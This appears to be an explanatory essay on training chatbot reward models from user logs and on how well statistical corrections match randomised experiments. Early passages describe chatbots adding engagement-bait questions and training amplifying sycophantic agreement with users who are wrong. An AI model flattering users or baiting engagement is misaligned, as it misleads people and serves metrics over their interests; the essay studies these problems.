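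In the last two rows the user views eight items, but the visit is worth nothing in one case and 4.8 in the other. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell these cases apart. If it keeps raising p, visits become longer until p passes 0.75, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest visits are always the ones worth nothing to the user. A randomised experiment wouldn't reveal the problem, since it would correctly show that both changes lengthen visits from five items to eight.

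Chatbots could have the same problem. Suppose the chatbot ends its answer about ibuprofen with "Want to know which painkiller most people take wrongly?" More users would continue the conversation, and a developer who counts that as a sign of satisfaction would reward the trick. A labeller who reads the whole answer can give it a lower rating.

Kleinberg and colleagues offer a theory but don't measure how often behaviour and judgment diverge. Their argument also applies mainly to signals such as staying and returning. A user who writes "this is wrong" is making a considered judgment too, and a labeller who clicks through hundreds of pairs may be acting on impulse.

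### How reliable labels are

People often contradict their own labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

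Different people often disagree with one another. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed in almost 80% of 300 comparisons, above the more usual 60–75%. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each chatbot turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two AI annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples, and predicts that people would disagree more.

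One problem is that a person asking about ibuprofen knows which tablets they take, and the labeller doesn't. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators judged which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying. Two annotators gave the same verdict 47% of the time, or 65% excluding ties. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly tested whether an outsider can infer a user's experience from a transcript.

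Random disagreement matters less than a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, though that bias can be very small. In the data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback greatly amplifies even a slight bias towards length.

Labellers also tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader rate how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human preference labels. Labellers preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Some of this is harmless, because the user is often right.

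The datasets differ more when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF paid workers to play the part of users, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values. These groups also saw different questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who judges. Still, the strongest preference for misplaced agreement came from people judging replies to their own claims, as people whose feedback is recorded in logs also do.

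*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines when training makes this bias worse. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), training makes the chatbot more agreeable if, among the starting model's answers, those that endorse the user's view tend to receive higher scores from the reward model. The argument doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to reward models trained on interaction logs.

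Users and hired annotators can want opposite things. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, automatically searched seven preference datasets for features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, adjusting for length. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, while going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, which HH-RLHF's annotators disliked. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found that arena voters, unlike the annotators of two other datasets, showed no preference for polite answers. Developers who pool such datasets may be training their reward model on contradictory preferences.

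Developers can repair some of these faults because they control how they collect labels. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that handle both images and text, better instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. Movva and colleagues changed the labels on harmful examples from Chatbot Arena and trained a reward model on the new labels. The model's safety score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark improved by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. They had to overrule the voters' choices to do this, much as Peng and colleagues did when they corrected users' complaints about refusals.

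## The case for logs after statistical correction

Supporters of statistical correction accept most of the case against raw logs, but argue that the distortions follow patterns and that developers can remove any pattern they can estimate. Pollsters similarly give each young respondent more weight when young people answer their calls less often than pensioners. If this worked for chatbot users, developers could use their large, inexpensive logs without assuming the raw counts are accurate.

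Wang and colleagues, several of whom work for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, developed a method called ImplicitRM for this purpose. It learns from one kind of behaviour, such as copying, and assumes that users copy an answer exactly when they like it and are disposed to act:

Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the user copied the answer, Y* is 1 if they liked it, and T is 1 if they would copy an answer they liked. Each is otherwise 0, and only Y appears in the log. A copy means that the user liked the answer, but a missing copy is ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the answer or may not be someone who copies answers they like. The simplest approach is to treat every missing reaction as a dislike, as Han and colleagues did with missing hearts.

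Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, because some cases are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative. Standard methods usually assume that the known positives are a random sample of all the positives. Here that would mean satisfied users copy every kind of answer equally often, which is implausible if people copy facts but not small talk.

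### Dividing by the propensity

To illustrate how a correction would work, suppose that users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 90% of its chat answers, but copy the two kinds at very different rates.

| | Factual answers | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users who liked the answer | 60% | 90% |
| Satisfied users who copied it (propensity) | 50% | 5% |
| Copy rate in the log | 30% | 4.5% |
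| Copy rate divided by the true propensity | 60% | 90% |
| The same, if the developer puts the chat propensity at 10% | 60% | 45% |

In the raw log, factual answers look almost seven times as good as chat answers. Dividing each copy rate by the propensity restores the true shares and the right order. With this method, called inverse-propensity weighting, a developer would weight each copied answer by one over its propensity, so that a copied factual answer counts as two satisfied users and a copied chat answer as twenty.

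The result depends heavily on the estimated propensities. If the developer estimates that 10% of satisfied chat users copy the answer when the true figure is 5%, the factual answers rank higher again. The order flips once the estimate reaches 7.5%, so an error of 2.5 percentage points undoes the correction.

Small propensities also make the result noisy. According to *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025), cases with very large weights can dominate the estimate. In a log of 100 chat answers, users would copy four or five on average. They could easily copy three or six by chance, which would make the corrected share of satisfied users 60% or an impossible 120%. A large company can solve this problem by collecting more data, but if its propensity is wrong, more data will only bring the estimate closer to an incorrect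 45%.

### Four hidden groups

ImplicitRM estimates the propensities together with users' preferences, so it doesn't require them in advance. Wang and colleagues divide the answers into four groups, by whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was disposed to act. The table shows the groups for 1,000 answers of each kind, using the figures above.

| Group | Copied? | Factual answers | Chat answers |
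|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, user disposed to act | Yes | 300 | 45 |
| Liked, user not disposed to act | No | 300 | 855 |
| Disliked, user disposed to act | No | 200 | 5 |
| Disliked, user not disposed to act | No | 200 | 95 |

The log shows which answers users copied but doesn't separate the other three groups, whose sizes determine what it means when a user doesn't copy an answer. Users liked 300 of the 700 factual answers they didn't copy (43%), compared with 60% of factual answers overall. They liked 855 of the 955 chat answers they didn't copy (about 90%), the same as for chat answers overall. The lack of a copy is therefore evidence against a factual answer but almost no evidence either way about a chat answer.

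In general, if users like an answer with probability p and are disposed to act with probability t, the probability that they liked an answer they didn't copy is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

This formula requires that, for any given answer, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to act. Wang and colleagues assume this in their proofs.

ImplicitRM has two small neural networks that share a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. One network estimates p and serves as the reward model, while the other estimates t. Training alternates between two steps:

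1. The current values of p and t give the probability that each uncopied answer belongs to each of the three uncopied groups. All copied answers belong to the first group in the table.
2. With these probabilities held fixed, training adjusts both networks to match them. It moves p towards the combined probability of the two liked groups, and t towards that of the two groups whose users were disposed to act.

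A copied answer thus counts as fully liked. An uncopied chat answer might count as 90% liked and 10% disliked, which makes its loss −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p).

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would calculate from users' true preferences, provided that the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. That is a strong assumption, because anyone who knew the true group probabilities could work out what users liked from the ratio of likes to dislikes among users who weren't disposed to act. This ratio is p/(1 − p), or 9 to 1 for the chat answers. The theorem shows that the training target is right once both networks are right, but not that training will make them right.

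### Results on simulated logs

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of ratings. HelpSteer has human ratings of helpfulness, UltraFeedback has GPT-4's overall scores, and PKU-SafeRLHF has grades of how harmful each answer is. The researchers split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked, then simulated which answers users would copy. They trained reward models on the simulated copies and compared the models' predictions with the original labels. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

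| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (uncopied means disliked) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best rival method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM scored highest on all three datasets. Simple inverse-propensity weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and made almost no difference on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods are designed for data with both likes and dislikes, and that adapting them to data on copying meant treating every uncopied answer as disliked. Giving more weight to the copied answers doesn't reveal which uncopied answers users liked.

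The best rival method, which differed by dataset, achieved 83% to 88% of ImplicitRM's improvement over no correction. The rivals may have done so well because of how the researchers simulated copying. They gave every user a 100% chance of acting on a liked answer and a 50% chance of acting on a disliked one, but the second figure doesn't affect the log because simulated users never copy answers they dislike. The researchers then hid copies at random until the chosen share of liked answers had one. As described, the simulation has users copy all kinds of liked answers at the same rate. It therefore seems to match the assumption behind the standard methods and to leave out the difference between factual answers and chat, which was a main reason for developing ImplicitRM.

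Uniform copying also makes the uncorrected log less misleading. If users copy half of the answers they like, whatever the topic, every copy rate is half the share of satisfied users, but the rates still rank answers correctly. A reward model trained on them can then rank answers perfectly and still have a poor R² for predicting satisfaction. Suppose users like half of all answers and the model can tell exactly which ones. After training on the copies, it predicts 0.5 for every liked answer and 0 for every disliked one, and its R² is 0.5. If users copy only a tenth of the answers they like, its R² falls to −0.62, although its ranking is still perfect.

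The improvements in R² may therefore come largely from raising predictions that were too low, which a developer who only wants to rank answers doesn't need. This would fit another of the paper's results. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over no correction was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the answers they liked, but only 0.10 when they copied 90%. Even 10% is high for a signal as rare as hearts.

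Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM with the propensity network switched off. R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65, which they took as evidence that propensities differ between answers. In their simulation, however, propensities differed only between liked and disliked answers, so R² may have fallen just because the fixed value used was wrong.

ImplicitRM also had some help from preference labels, because by default its networks ran on top of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a reward model trained on preference pairs. But the method didn't depend on that model, and with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, it still raised R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.48 to 0.75.

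The researchers then used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train chatbots, a task in which ranking does matter. They tested each chatbot with prompts from HarmBench, which measures resistance to harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, an AI judge rated about 93% of the answers safe after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% without correction and 91% with the best rival method. This suggests that the correction improved the ranking too.

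But the safety test assumes that users like harmless answers. Its simulated users copied answers because the dataset rated them as less harmful. Real users who ask for something dangerous may well copy the harmful answer, just as WildChat users complained about refusals. If ImplicitRM estimated these users' preferences perfectly, it would reward the answers that a developer wants to prevent.

### Feedback that is wrong as well as missing

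ImplicitRM treats every copy as proof that the user liked the answer, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, for example when someone clicks by mistake. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, tries to correct for mistaken feedback and selection bias together. It adjusts the loss for errors in the recorded feedback and weights each case by the inverse of the probability that a user gives feedback on that answer.

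Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, another paper from this group, give one formula for adjusting a loss in this way. Let μ be the probability that the log records a liked answer as disliked, and ν the probability of the opposite error. If users like a share p of the answers, the share recorded as liked is

q = (1 − μ − ν)p + ν

and the developer can recover p as (q − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). Suppose that the log records 50% of answers as liked, that μ is 10%, and that ν is 20%. The true share is then 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The corrected loss applies the same reasoning to single examples. For an answer recorded as liked, it is

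[(1 − ν) × loss if liked − μ × loss if disliked] / (1 − μ − ν)

With these error rates, the developer takes 1.14 times the loss for a liked answer and subtracts 0.14 times the loss for a disliked one. The errors then cancel on average if μ and ν are right.

One pair of error rates for the whole log would be unrealistic. CleanRM gives the example of a user who asks to move an appointment to 10 a.m. and is told 2 p.m. Almost everyone will mark that answer down. When one answer offers practical help and another offers sympathy, people's reactions vary much more. A correction therefore needs separate error rates for each kind of case, and these are much harder to estimate.

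The weights in CausalRM are meant to deal with users who respond mainly when they feel strongly. Weights based only on the answer can't fully correct for this. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same answer and 600 of them like it. If 2% of the satisfied users and 8% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the log contains 12 likes and 32 dislikes. Only 27% of the feedback is positive, although 60% of the users were satisfied. The overall propensity is 4.4%, so every response gets a weight of about 23. Likes and dislikes grow by the same factor, so the positive share stays at 27%. To correct that share, the developer would need separate propensities for satisfied and dissatisfied users, and the log doesn't show who was satisfied.

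*CausalRM* reports gains of 32.7% on HarmBench and 49.2% on WildGuardMix, another safety test. The researchers tested their reward models on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the same datasets that *ImplicitRM* used. These datasets contain ratings that someone requested and don't record which answers users ignored, so the researchers presumably had to simulate the missing feedback here too.

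The three datasets are also unusually clean. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues used an automatic tool to check five public datasets for likely errors. The tool flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels in these three, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. SHP comes from votes on Reddit, so it is the closest of the five to an interaction log. Some of the flagged labels may reflect disagreements rather than errors, but a correction that works on HelpSteer could still fail on data like HH-RLHF or SHP.

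### Why many explanations fit the same log

Better simulations would not remove a more basic problem. In ImplicitRM's model, the probability that a user copies an answer is p × t. Statisticians measure how well a pair of estimates fits the log by its log-likelihood, which is

Σ [ Y ln(pt) + (1 − Y) ln(1 − pt) ]

Here p and t appear only as a product, so any two pairs of values with the same product fit the log equally well. The table shows four explanations for a log in which users copied 45 of 1,000 chat answers.

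| Users who liked the answer (p) | Propensity (t) | Expected copies | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 45 | −183.5 |
| 45% | 10% | 45 | −183.5 |
| 9% | 50% | 45 | −183.5 |
| 4.5% | 100% | 45 | −183.5 |

The first row is the truth in the invented example. The last row is the uncorrected reading, which assumes that users disliked everything they didn't copy. A log of a billion conversations would give a very precise estimate of the 4.5% copy rate but no evidence for one row over another.

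Alternating between the two networks doesn't determine which values of p and t are correct. If training has reached a p of 45% and a t of 10%, the formula for uncopied answers implies that users liked 405 of the 955 answers they didn't copy. Adding the 45 copied answers gives 450 out of 1,000, so the estimate stays at 45%. If training had instead reached 90% and 5%, the same calculation would give 855 plus 45, and the estimate would stay at 90%. The outcome can therefore depend on where training starts. The two networks could even swap roles, since a p of 5% and a t of 90% also fit the log.

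Under this model, users liked every answer they copied, so they must have liked at least 30% of the factual answers and at least 4.5% of the chat answers. Either share could be as high as 100%, so the log doesn't show which kind of answer users liked more.

Mistaken feedback causes the same difficulty. In the log where 50% of answers were recorded as liked, the true share is 43% if μ is 10% and ν is 20%, but 67% if μ is 30% and ν is 10%. Copying is a special case of this error model with ν equal to zero and μ equal to 1 − t, where the correction reduces to dividing by the propensity. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues state that error rates which vary from case to case are "generally unidentifiable from noisy feedback alone". They therefore add a small set of trusted labels, although several of them had also worked on ImplicitRM, which uses none.

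### What would have to be true

A developer who wants a single answer from the log has to add an assumption. The assumption can be useful without being exactly right, and researchers in other fields have tested how closely propensity methods match the results of randomised experiments. But different assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same log.

The simplest assumption is that satisfied users copy all answers at the same rate. Copy rates then rank answers correctly without any correction. To find out how many users were satisfied, the developer also needs a reference point, such as a type of answer that nearly everyone likes. If users copy 40% of those answers, satisfied users' propensity to copy is about 40%, so a copy rate of 20% elsewhere means that about half the users were satisfied. However, Wang and colleagues have good reason to reject uniform copying, and without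 that assumption the reference point gives the propensity only for that one type of answer.

The developer could instead assume that liking and copying have separate causes. Perhaps people copy less on a phone than on a computer, but the device doesn't affect whether they like an answer, and the answer doesn't affect how inclined they are to copy. Comparing copy rates among phone users would then rank the answers correctly. The assumption fails in the example of facts and small talk, because the type of question influences both liking and copying. ImplicitRM doesn't separate the causes either, since both of its networks receive the same information about the prompt and answer.

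The developer could also restrict the shape of the estimates, for instance by assuming that liking and copying each follow a particular curve as answers get longer. Fewer pairs of estimates, perhaps only one, would then match the copy rates at every length. But the conclusion would depend on the chosen curves, and other curves could fit the log just as well. ImplicitRM restricts its estimates more loosely, by using small networks and stopping training early. These choices may have led it to good solutions in the simulations, but Wang and colleagues don't show that they would do so in a real log.

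The remaining option is to get information from outside the log. If the developer asked a random sample of chat users whether they liked the answer and 90% said yes, a copy rate of 4.5% would imply a propensity of 5%. That estimate would hold for chat answers as a group, as long as the people who replied were typical. But the developer would then be asking people to judge answers, which the correction was supposed to make unnecessary.

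## How observational estimates fared against experiments in job training, education and medicine

Within-study comparisons show how close adjusted estimates come to the results of a randomised experiment. Most start from a finished experiment. The researchers set its control group aside and replace it with outsiders who never received the treatment, so that they face the problem they would have faced without an experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who took a training course later earn $16,000 a year and the experiment's control group earns $15,000, while a comparison group from a national survey earns $15,800 after adjustment. The experiment puts the effect of the course at $1,000 and the observational estimate puts it at $200, so

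bias = observational estimate − experimental estimate = $200 − $1,000 = −$800

Both estimates use the same trained people, so their earnings cancel out and the bias is the control group's average earnings minus the comparison group's. To compare studies with different outcomes, researchers divide the bias by the outcome's standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. If the standard deviation of earnings were $8,000, this bias would be −0.10 standard deviations.

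In a rarer design, researchers first assign people at random to one of two arms. In one arm, researchers also assign the treatment at random, and in the other, people choose their own. Both arms contain the same kind of people and use the same treatments and measures, so they differ only in how people come to receive a treatment. An outside comparison group may differ in other ways, because its members may live elsewhere or have answered different survey questions.

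### The job-training dispute

The method goes back to LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). The paper used National Supported Work, an American programme of the 1970s that gave up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects. The women were on welfare, and the men had used drugs, committed crimes or dropped out of school. In the experiment, training raised 1978 earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

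LaLonde then replaced the control groups with people from two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). The men in these surveys were about ten years older than the trainees and had earned roughly $14,000 (CPS) or $19,000 (PSID) in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. LaLonde tried seven regression models, which adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and race. Many produced large negative estimates, as if training had reduced earnings. The estimates varied widely from model to model, and standard tests of model fit did little to identify the accurate ones.

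In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion with the same programme. They kept only the 185 of the 297 trainees whose 1974 earnings were on record, because people often enter training after a bad year, and a single year of earnings can make them look poorer than they normally are. In the experiment, training raised these men's later earnings by an average of $1,794. Dehejia and Wahba used each man's background and past earnings to estimate his propensity, or probability of being in the programme, and compared trainees only with survey members who had similar propensities. In the simplest version of this method, the researcher pairs each trainee with the survey member whose propensity is closest and averages the differences in later earnings.

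*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that, before adjustment, the 185 trainees earned $8,497 less than the CPS men and $15,204 less than the PSID men. Matching changed these deficits to gains of $1,589 and $1,869, both close to the experimental result.

*Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (Smith and Todd) showed that such estimates depend heavily on which variables go into the propensity model and which trainees go into the sample. The models that had worked for Dehejia and Wahba failed on LaLonde's full sample of men and on a smaller group of 108 trainees. Dehejia (2005) replied in *Practical propensity score matching* that each pairing of trainees and survey needs its own model, chosen to make the matched groups alike in background. He reported results from such models, then swapped the models between samples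 to see whether the estimates held.

| Sample of trainees | Experiment | Tailored model, CPS | Tailored model, PSID | Swapped models, CPS | Swapped models, PSID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde (297) | $886 | $880 | $863 | −$1,419 to −$473 | −$37 to $247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba (185) | $1,794 | $1,589 | $1,869 | $1,283 to $1,867 | $1,313 to $1,991 |
| Smith and Todd (108) | $2,717 | $2,705 | $2,711 | −$77 to $184 | $417 to $1,494 |

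The tailored models came within $205 of the experiment's result in all six cases, and within $25 in four. Some of that closeness must be luck, because the standard errors of these estimates, which measure the typical size of chance errors, ran from $817 to $1,474. Even an unbiased method would often miss by several hundred dollars.

Dehejia argued that a careful researcher who swapped the models would know to reject the estimates for the LaLonde and Smith–Todd samples and keep those for Dehejia's own sample. He did not claim that matching always works. On this view, the method is safe because researchers can detect when it fails, although they get no usable answer for two of the three samples.

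Imbens and Xu cast doubt on the estimates that pass this check. They reanalysed the Dehejia–Wahba sample with ten methods, ranging from a simple difference in averages to machine learning, then repeated the analysis after dropping people who had no close counterpart in the other group. With the CPS comparison group, the estimates then agreed well with one another and with the experimental result for the remaining trainees, $1,911. With the PSID comparison group, all the estimates were negative, while the experiment showed a gain of $306. The samples were small enough for chance to explain that difference. Dropping people had lowered the experimental figure from $1,794 to $306 because it changed whose gains the study measured.

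They then ran a placebo test, in which researchers look for an effect that can't exist. Training began after 1975, so it couldn't have changed what people earned that year. Every method still found a large negative "effect" on 1975 earnings, even with the CPS. The groups therefore differed in ways that the remaining variables didn't capture. Earnings in 1975 might account for that difference, and the main analysis adjusts for them. But the cause might also be something nobody recorded, such as perseverance, in which case the good match with the experiment would be a coincidence. For the women, many modern methods also came close to the experimental result but failed a placebo test on the number of children the women had in 1975.

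An accurate average can also hide large errors for particular people. With the full CPS group, one method that nearly reproduced the average effect gave estimates from −$5,667 to $7,102 for trainees with different backgrounds, while the experimental data gave a range of −$236 to $3,817. The observational estimates implied that training had harmed more than a quarter of the trainees. Dropping people without counterparts narrowed the range to between −$2,877 and $5,758, still wider than the experimental range.

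### Students who chose their own treatment

Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008) randomly split 445 college students into two groups. They randomly assigned students in one group to mathematics or vocabulary exercises, and let students in the other group choose. They concluded that results from the second group, once adjusted for differences between the students who chose each kind of exercise, can come close to those of an experiment.

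Eckles and Bakshy (2017), who ran a far larger comparison on Facebook, object in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* that there may have been no bias to remove. Even before adjustment, the estimate from the students who chose was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. By a rough calculation, if the 445 students had split evenly between the arms and between the exercises, a bias would have had to exceed about 0.37 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance. A replication with 202 students had the same problem.

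The choice was also unusually simple, since every student knew about both exercises and could choose either. Outside the laboratory, people may go without a treatment because they have never heard of it or can't afford it. Adjusting for reasons like these is probably harder than adjusting for a preference between two exercises.

### Which studies came close

Single comparisons are often too small to settle much, so Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, pooled 39 of them. Most concerned school achievement, and others covered job training, welfare and health. The researchers sorted the observational estimates by three features:

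- a pretest, meaning an earlier measurement of the outcome, such as last year's test score
- a local comparison group, which for a school programme means pupils in the same school district
- rich background data, covering at least four areas such as demographics, education, income and geography

They counted a bias of up to 0.10 standard deviations as tolerable. A change of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile of the class to the 54th. The table shows the average bias and its spread (the standard deviation of the bias across estimates). The last two columns show the chance that a new study's bias would be tolerable under two statistical models, the more cautious of which allows for more sources of uncertainty.

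| Features of the design | Average bias | Spread | Chance of tolerable bias, cautious model | Chance of tolerable bias, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | 0.55 | 26% | 10% |
| Rich data | 0.17 | 0.61 | 37% | 42% |
| Local group | 0.06 | 0.24 | 38% | 46% |
| Pretest | 0.00 | 0.15 | 55% | 63% |
| Local group and rich data | 0.15 | 0.42 | 47% | 21% |
| Pretest and rich data | 0.09 | 0.22 | 61% | 99% |
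| Pretest and local group | −0.01 | 0.15 | 64% | 96% |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.06 | 69% | 99% |

The pretest was the most useful single feature. Much of what makes one pupil outscore another this year also did so last year, so an earlier score captures some influences that nobody measured directly. Studies with rich background data but no pretest or local group did poorly, with a spread as wide as in studies with none of the three features.

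The rows aren't strictly comparable, however, because each contains a different set of studies. Some rows rest on only seven or eight estimates, and the 39 comparisons drew on just 25 experiments. Even with the best design, nearly all new studies would be accurate enough under one model, but only about two in three under the other. The chances fall to 86% and 59% for narrower results, such as the effect on one subgroup of pupils.

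Schools in England come close to the best case for observational estimates. Weidmann and Miratrix (2019), in *Lurking inferential monsters?*, used experiments on 14 programmes in primary schools, including chess lessons, free breakfasts and online mathematics tutoring. They matched each control school to a similar school outside the experiment, using pupils' earlier scores, past school results, budget, staffing and local crime. Comparing the matched schools on three outcomes per programme (mathematics, reading and writing) gave 42 estimates of bias.

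The average bias was −0.15 standard deviations before matching, enough to make a typical programme look harmful, and −0.01 after. Allowing for chance variation, the typical size of the bias, in either direction, was 0.03, and none of the 42 biases exceeded 0.11. A bias of 0.03 would hardly matter for a programme that raises scores by 0.20, but it would be half the effect of one that raises them by 0.06.

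These researchers had advantages that LaLonde lacked. Nearly all English pupils take the same national tests, so the outcome was measured the same way in both groups. The researchers could also choose from thousands of schools, and in most trials the typical school had more than 1,000 potential matches. School leaders largely made the decision to join, and the national records describe their schools in detail. Surveys are less likely to record the reasons people sign up for job training after losing work.

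Without these advantages, school studies have gone wrong too. Weidmann and Miratrix describe a comparison based on Tennessee's class-size experiment, in which the researchers had no earlier test scores. The bias averaged 0.17 standard deviations and ranged from −2.6 to 1.9 at individual sites. In another study, the programme deliberately targeted the worst-performing schools, so there were no comparable schools to match them with. Any adjustment would therefore rest on a guess about how such schools would have done without the programme.

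### Drug trials rebuilt from patient records

In medicine, observational studies have sometimes got the direction of a treatment's effect wrong. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the Women's Health Initiative, which included both an observational study and a randomised trial. In the observational data, hormone therapy after menopause seemed to protect women against coronary heart disease and stroke, but the trial found that it increased the risk. Many women in the observational study had started treatment before they enrolled, so those who suffered early harm were less likely to appear in the treated group, and better data on the remaining women would not have supplied the missing cases.

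Researchers try to avoid such mistakes with target trial emulation. They write down the trial they would ideally run, including who could take part, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would begin and what would count as an outcome. They then apply these rules to existing records. For hormone therapy, they would follow each woman from the day she started treatment, so that early heart attacks count. They still have to adjust for differences between the patients, usually by matching or weighting.

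The best-known test of this approach, RCT-DUPLICATE, used three American databases of health-insurance claims to emulate 32 trials. As *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* explains, the researchers picked trials whose treatments, patients and main outcomes they could identify in claims data, which made success more likely. The correlation between the trials' results and the emulations' results was 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Emulations that followed their trial's design more closely agreed better with its results.

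Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected a wider set of 106 pairs of trials and emulations, nearly all about drugs. They classed 62 as close emulations, in which the records captured the outcome and the comparison treatment reasonably well and the trial had no features that the records couldn't reproduce. The correlation between trial and emulation results was 0.83 for the close emulations and 0.58 for all 106 pairs. The difference between the two results was small enough to be due to chance in 54 of the 62 close pairs (87%) and 30 of the other 44 (68%). This standard is lenient, because a very imprecise estimate can be far off and still pass.

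Trials and observational estimates can disagree for reasons other than poor adjustment. A further analysis of 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials. Some treatments began in hospital, where claims data don't include them. Some trials made patients stop an existing treatment when they joined, which doctors rarely do in ordinary care. Some drugs took a long time to work, so the records understated their effects. In these cases, the trial and the emulation measured somewhat different things, so better statistics alone wouldn't have made them agree.

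The published record may also overstate how closely observational estimates match trial results. Only 17 of the 49 studies behind the 106 pairs had publicly registered a protocol. Without one, researchers who already know the trial's result can more easily choose the analysis that matches it.

### Accurate on average, unreliable case by case

An average can hide large errors because errors in opposite directions cancel. Wang, Tang and colleagues divided each emulation's estimate by the trial's and found an average ratio of 0.97 across the 106 pairs, a difference of 3%. But the ratio was 0.76 for blood clots in the veins and 1.20 for respiratory outcomes, so a doctor who assumed a 3% error for either kind of outcome would be far off.

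Older and broader evidence shows the same pattern. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 reviews that compared observational drug studies with randomised trials. The median ratio between the two kinds of estimate was 0.92, but 43.2% of the comparisons showed differences that the paper classes as extreme. In 17.6%, the estimates differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

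Someone who relies on a single study has to treat the spread of bias as an extra source of error, and a larger dataset won't reduce it. If s is the standard error and b is the spread of bias among similar studies, and the average bias is zero, the typical total error is

√(s² + b²)

If a huge dataset brings the standard error down to 0.01 standard deviations but the spread is 0.15, as in the studies that had only a pretest, the total error is still 0.15. A dataset a hundred times smaller, with a standard error of 0.10, would have a total error of about 0.18. The larger study's reported margin of error leaves out nearly all of its total error because it reflects only the standard error.

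Researchers can get more reliable answers by drawing conclusions only from large estimated effects. In *Using public clinical trial reports to evaluate observational study methods*, Steinberg, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2020) used insurance claims to estimate which of two drugs more often leads to a given side effect, and checked 291 of these relationships against trials. When the best method, a form of inverse-propensity weighting, estimated a difference in risk of more than 25%, it was right about both the existence and the direction of a strong effect 87% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But this rule found only 35% of the strong effects. With a stricter cut-off of 50%, the method was right 92% of the time but found only 20% of the strong effects.

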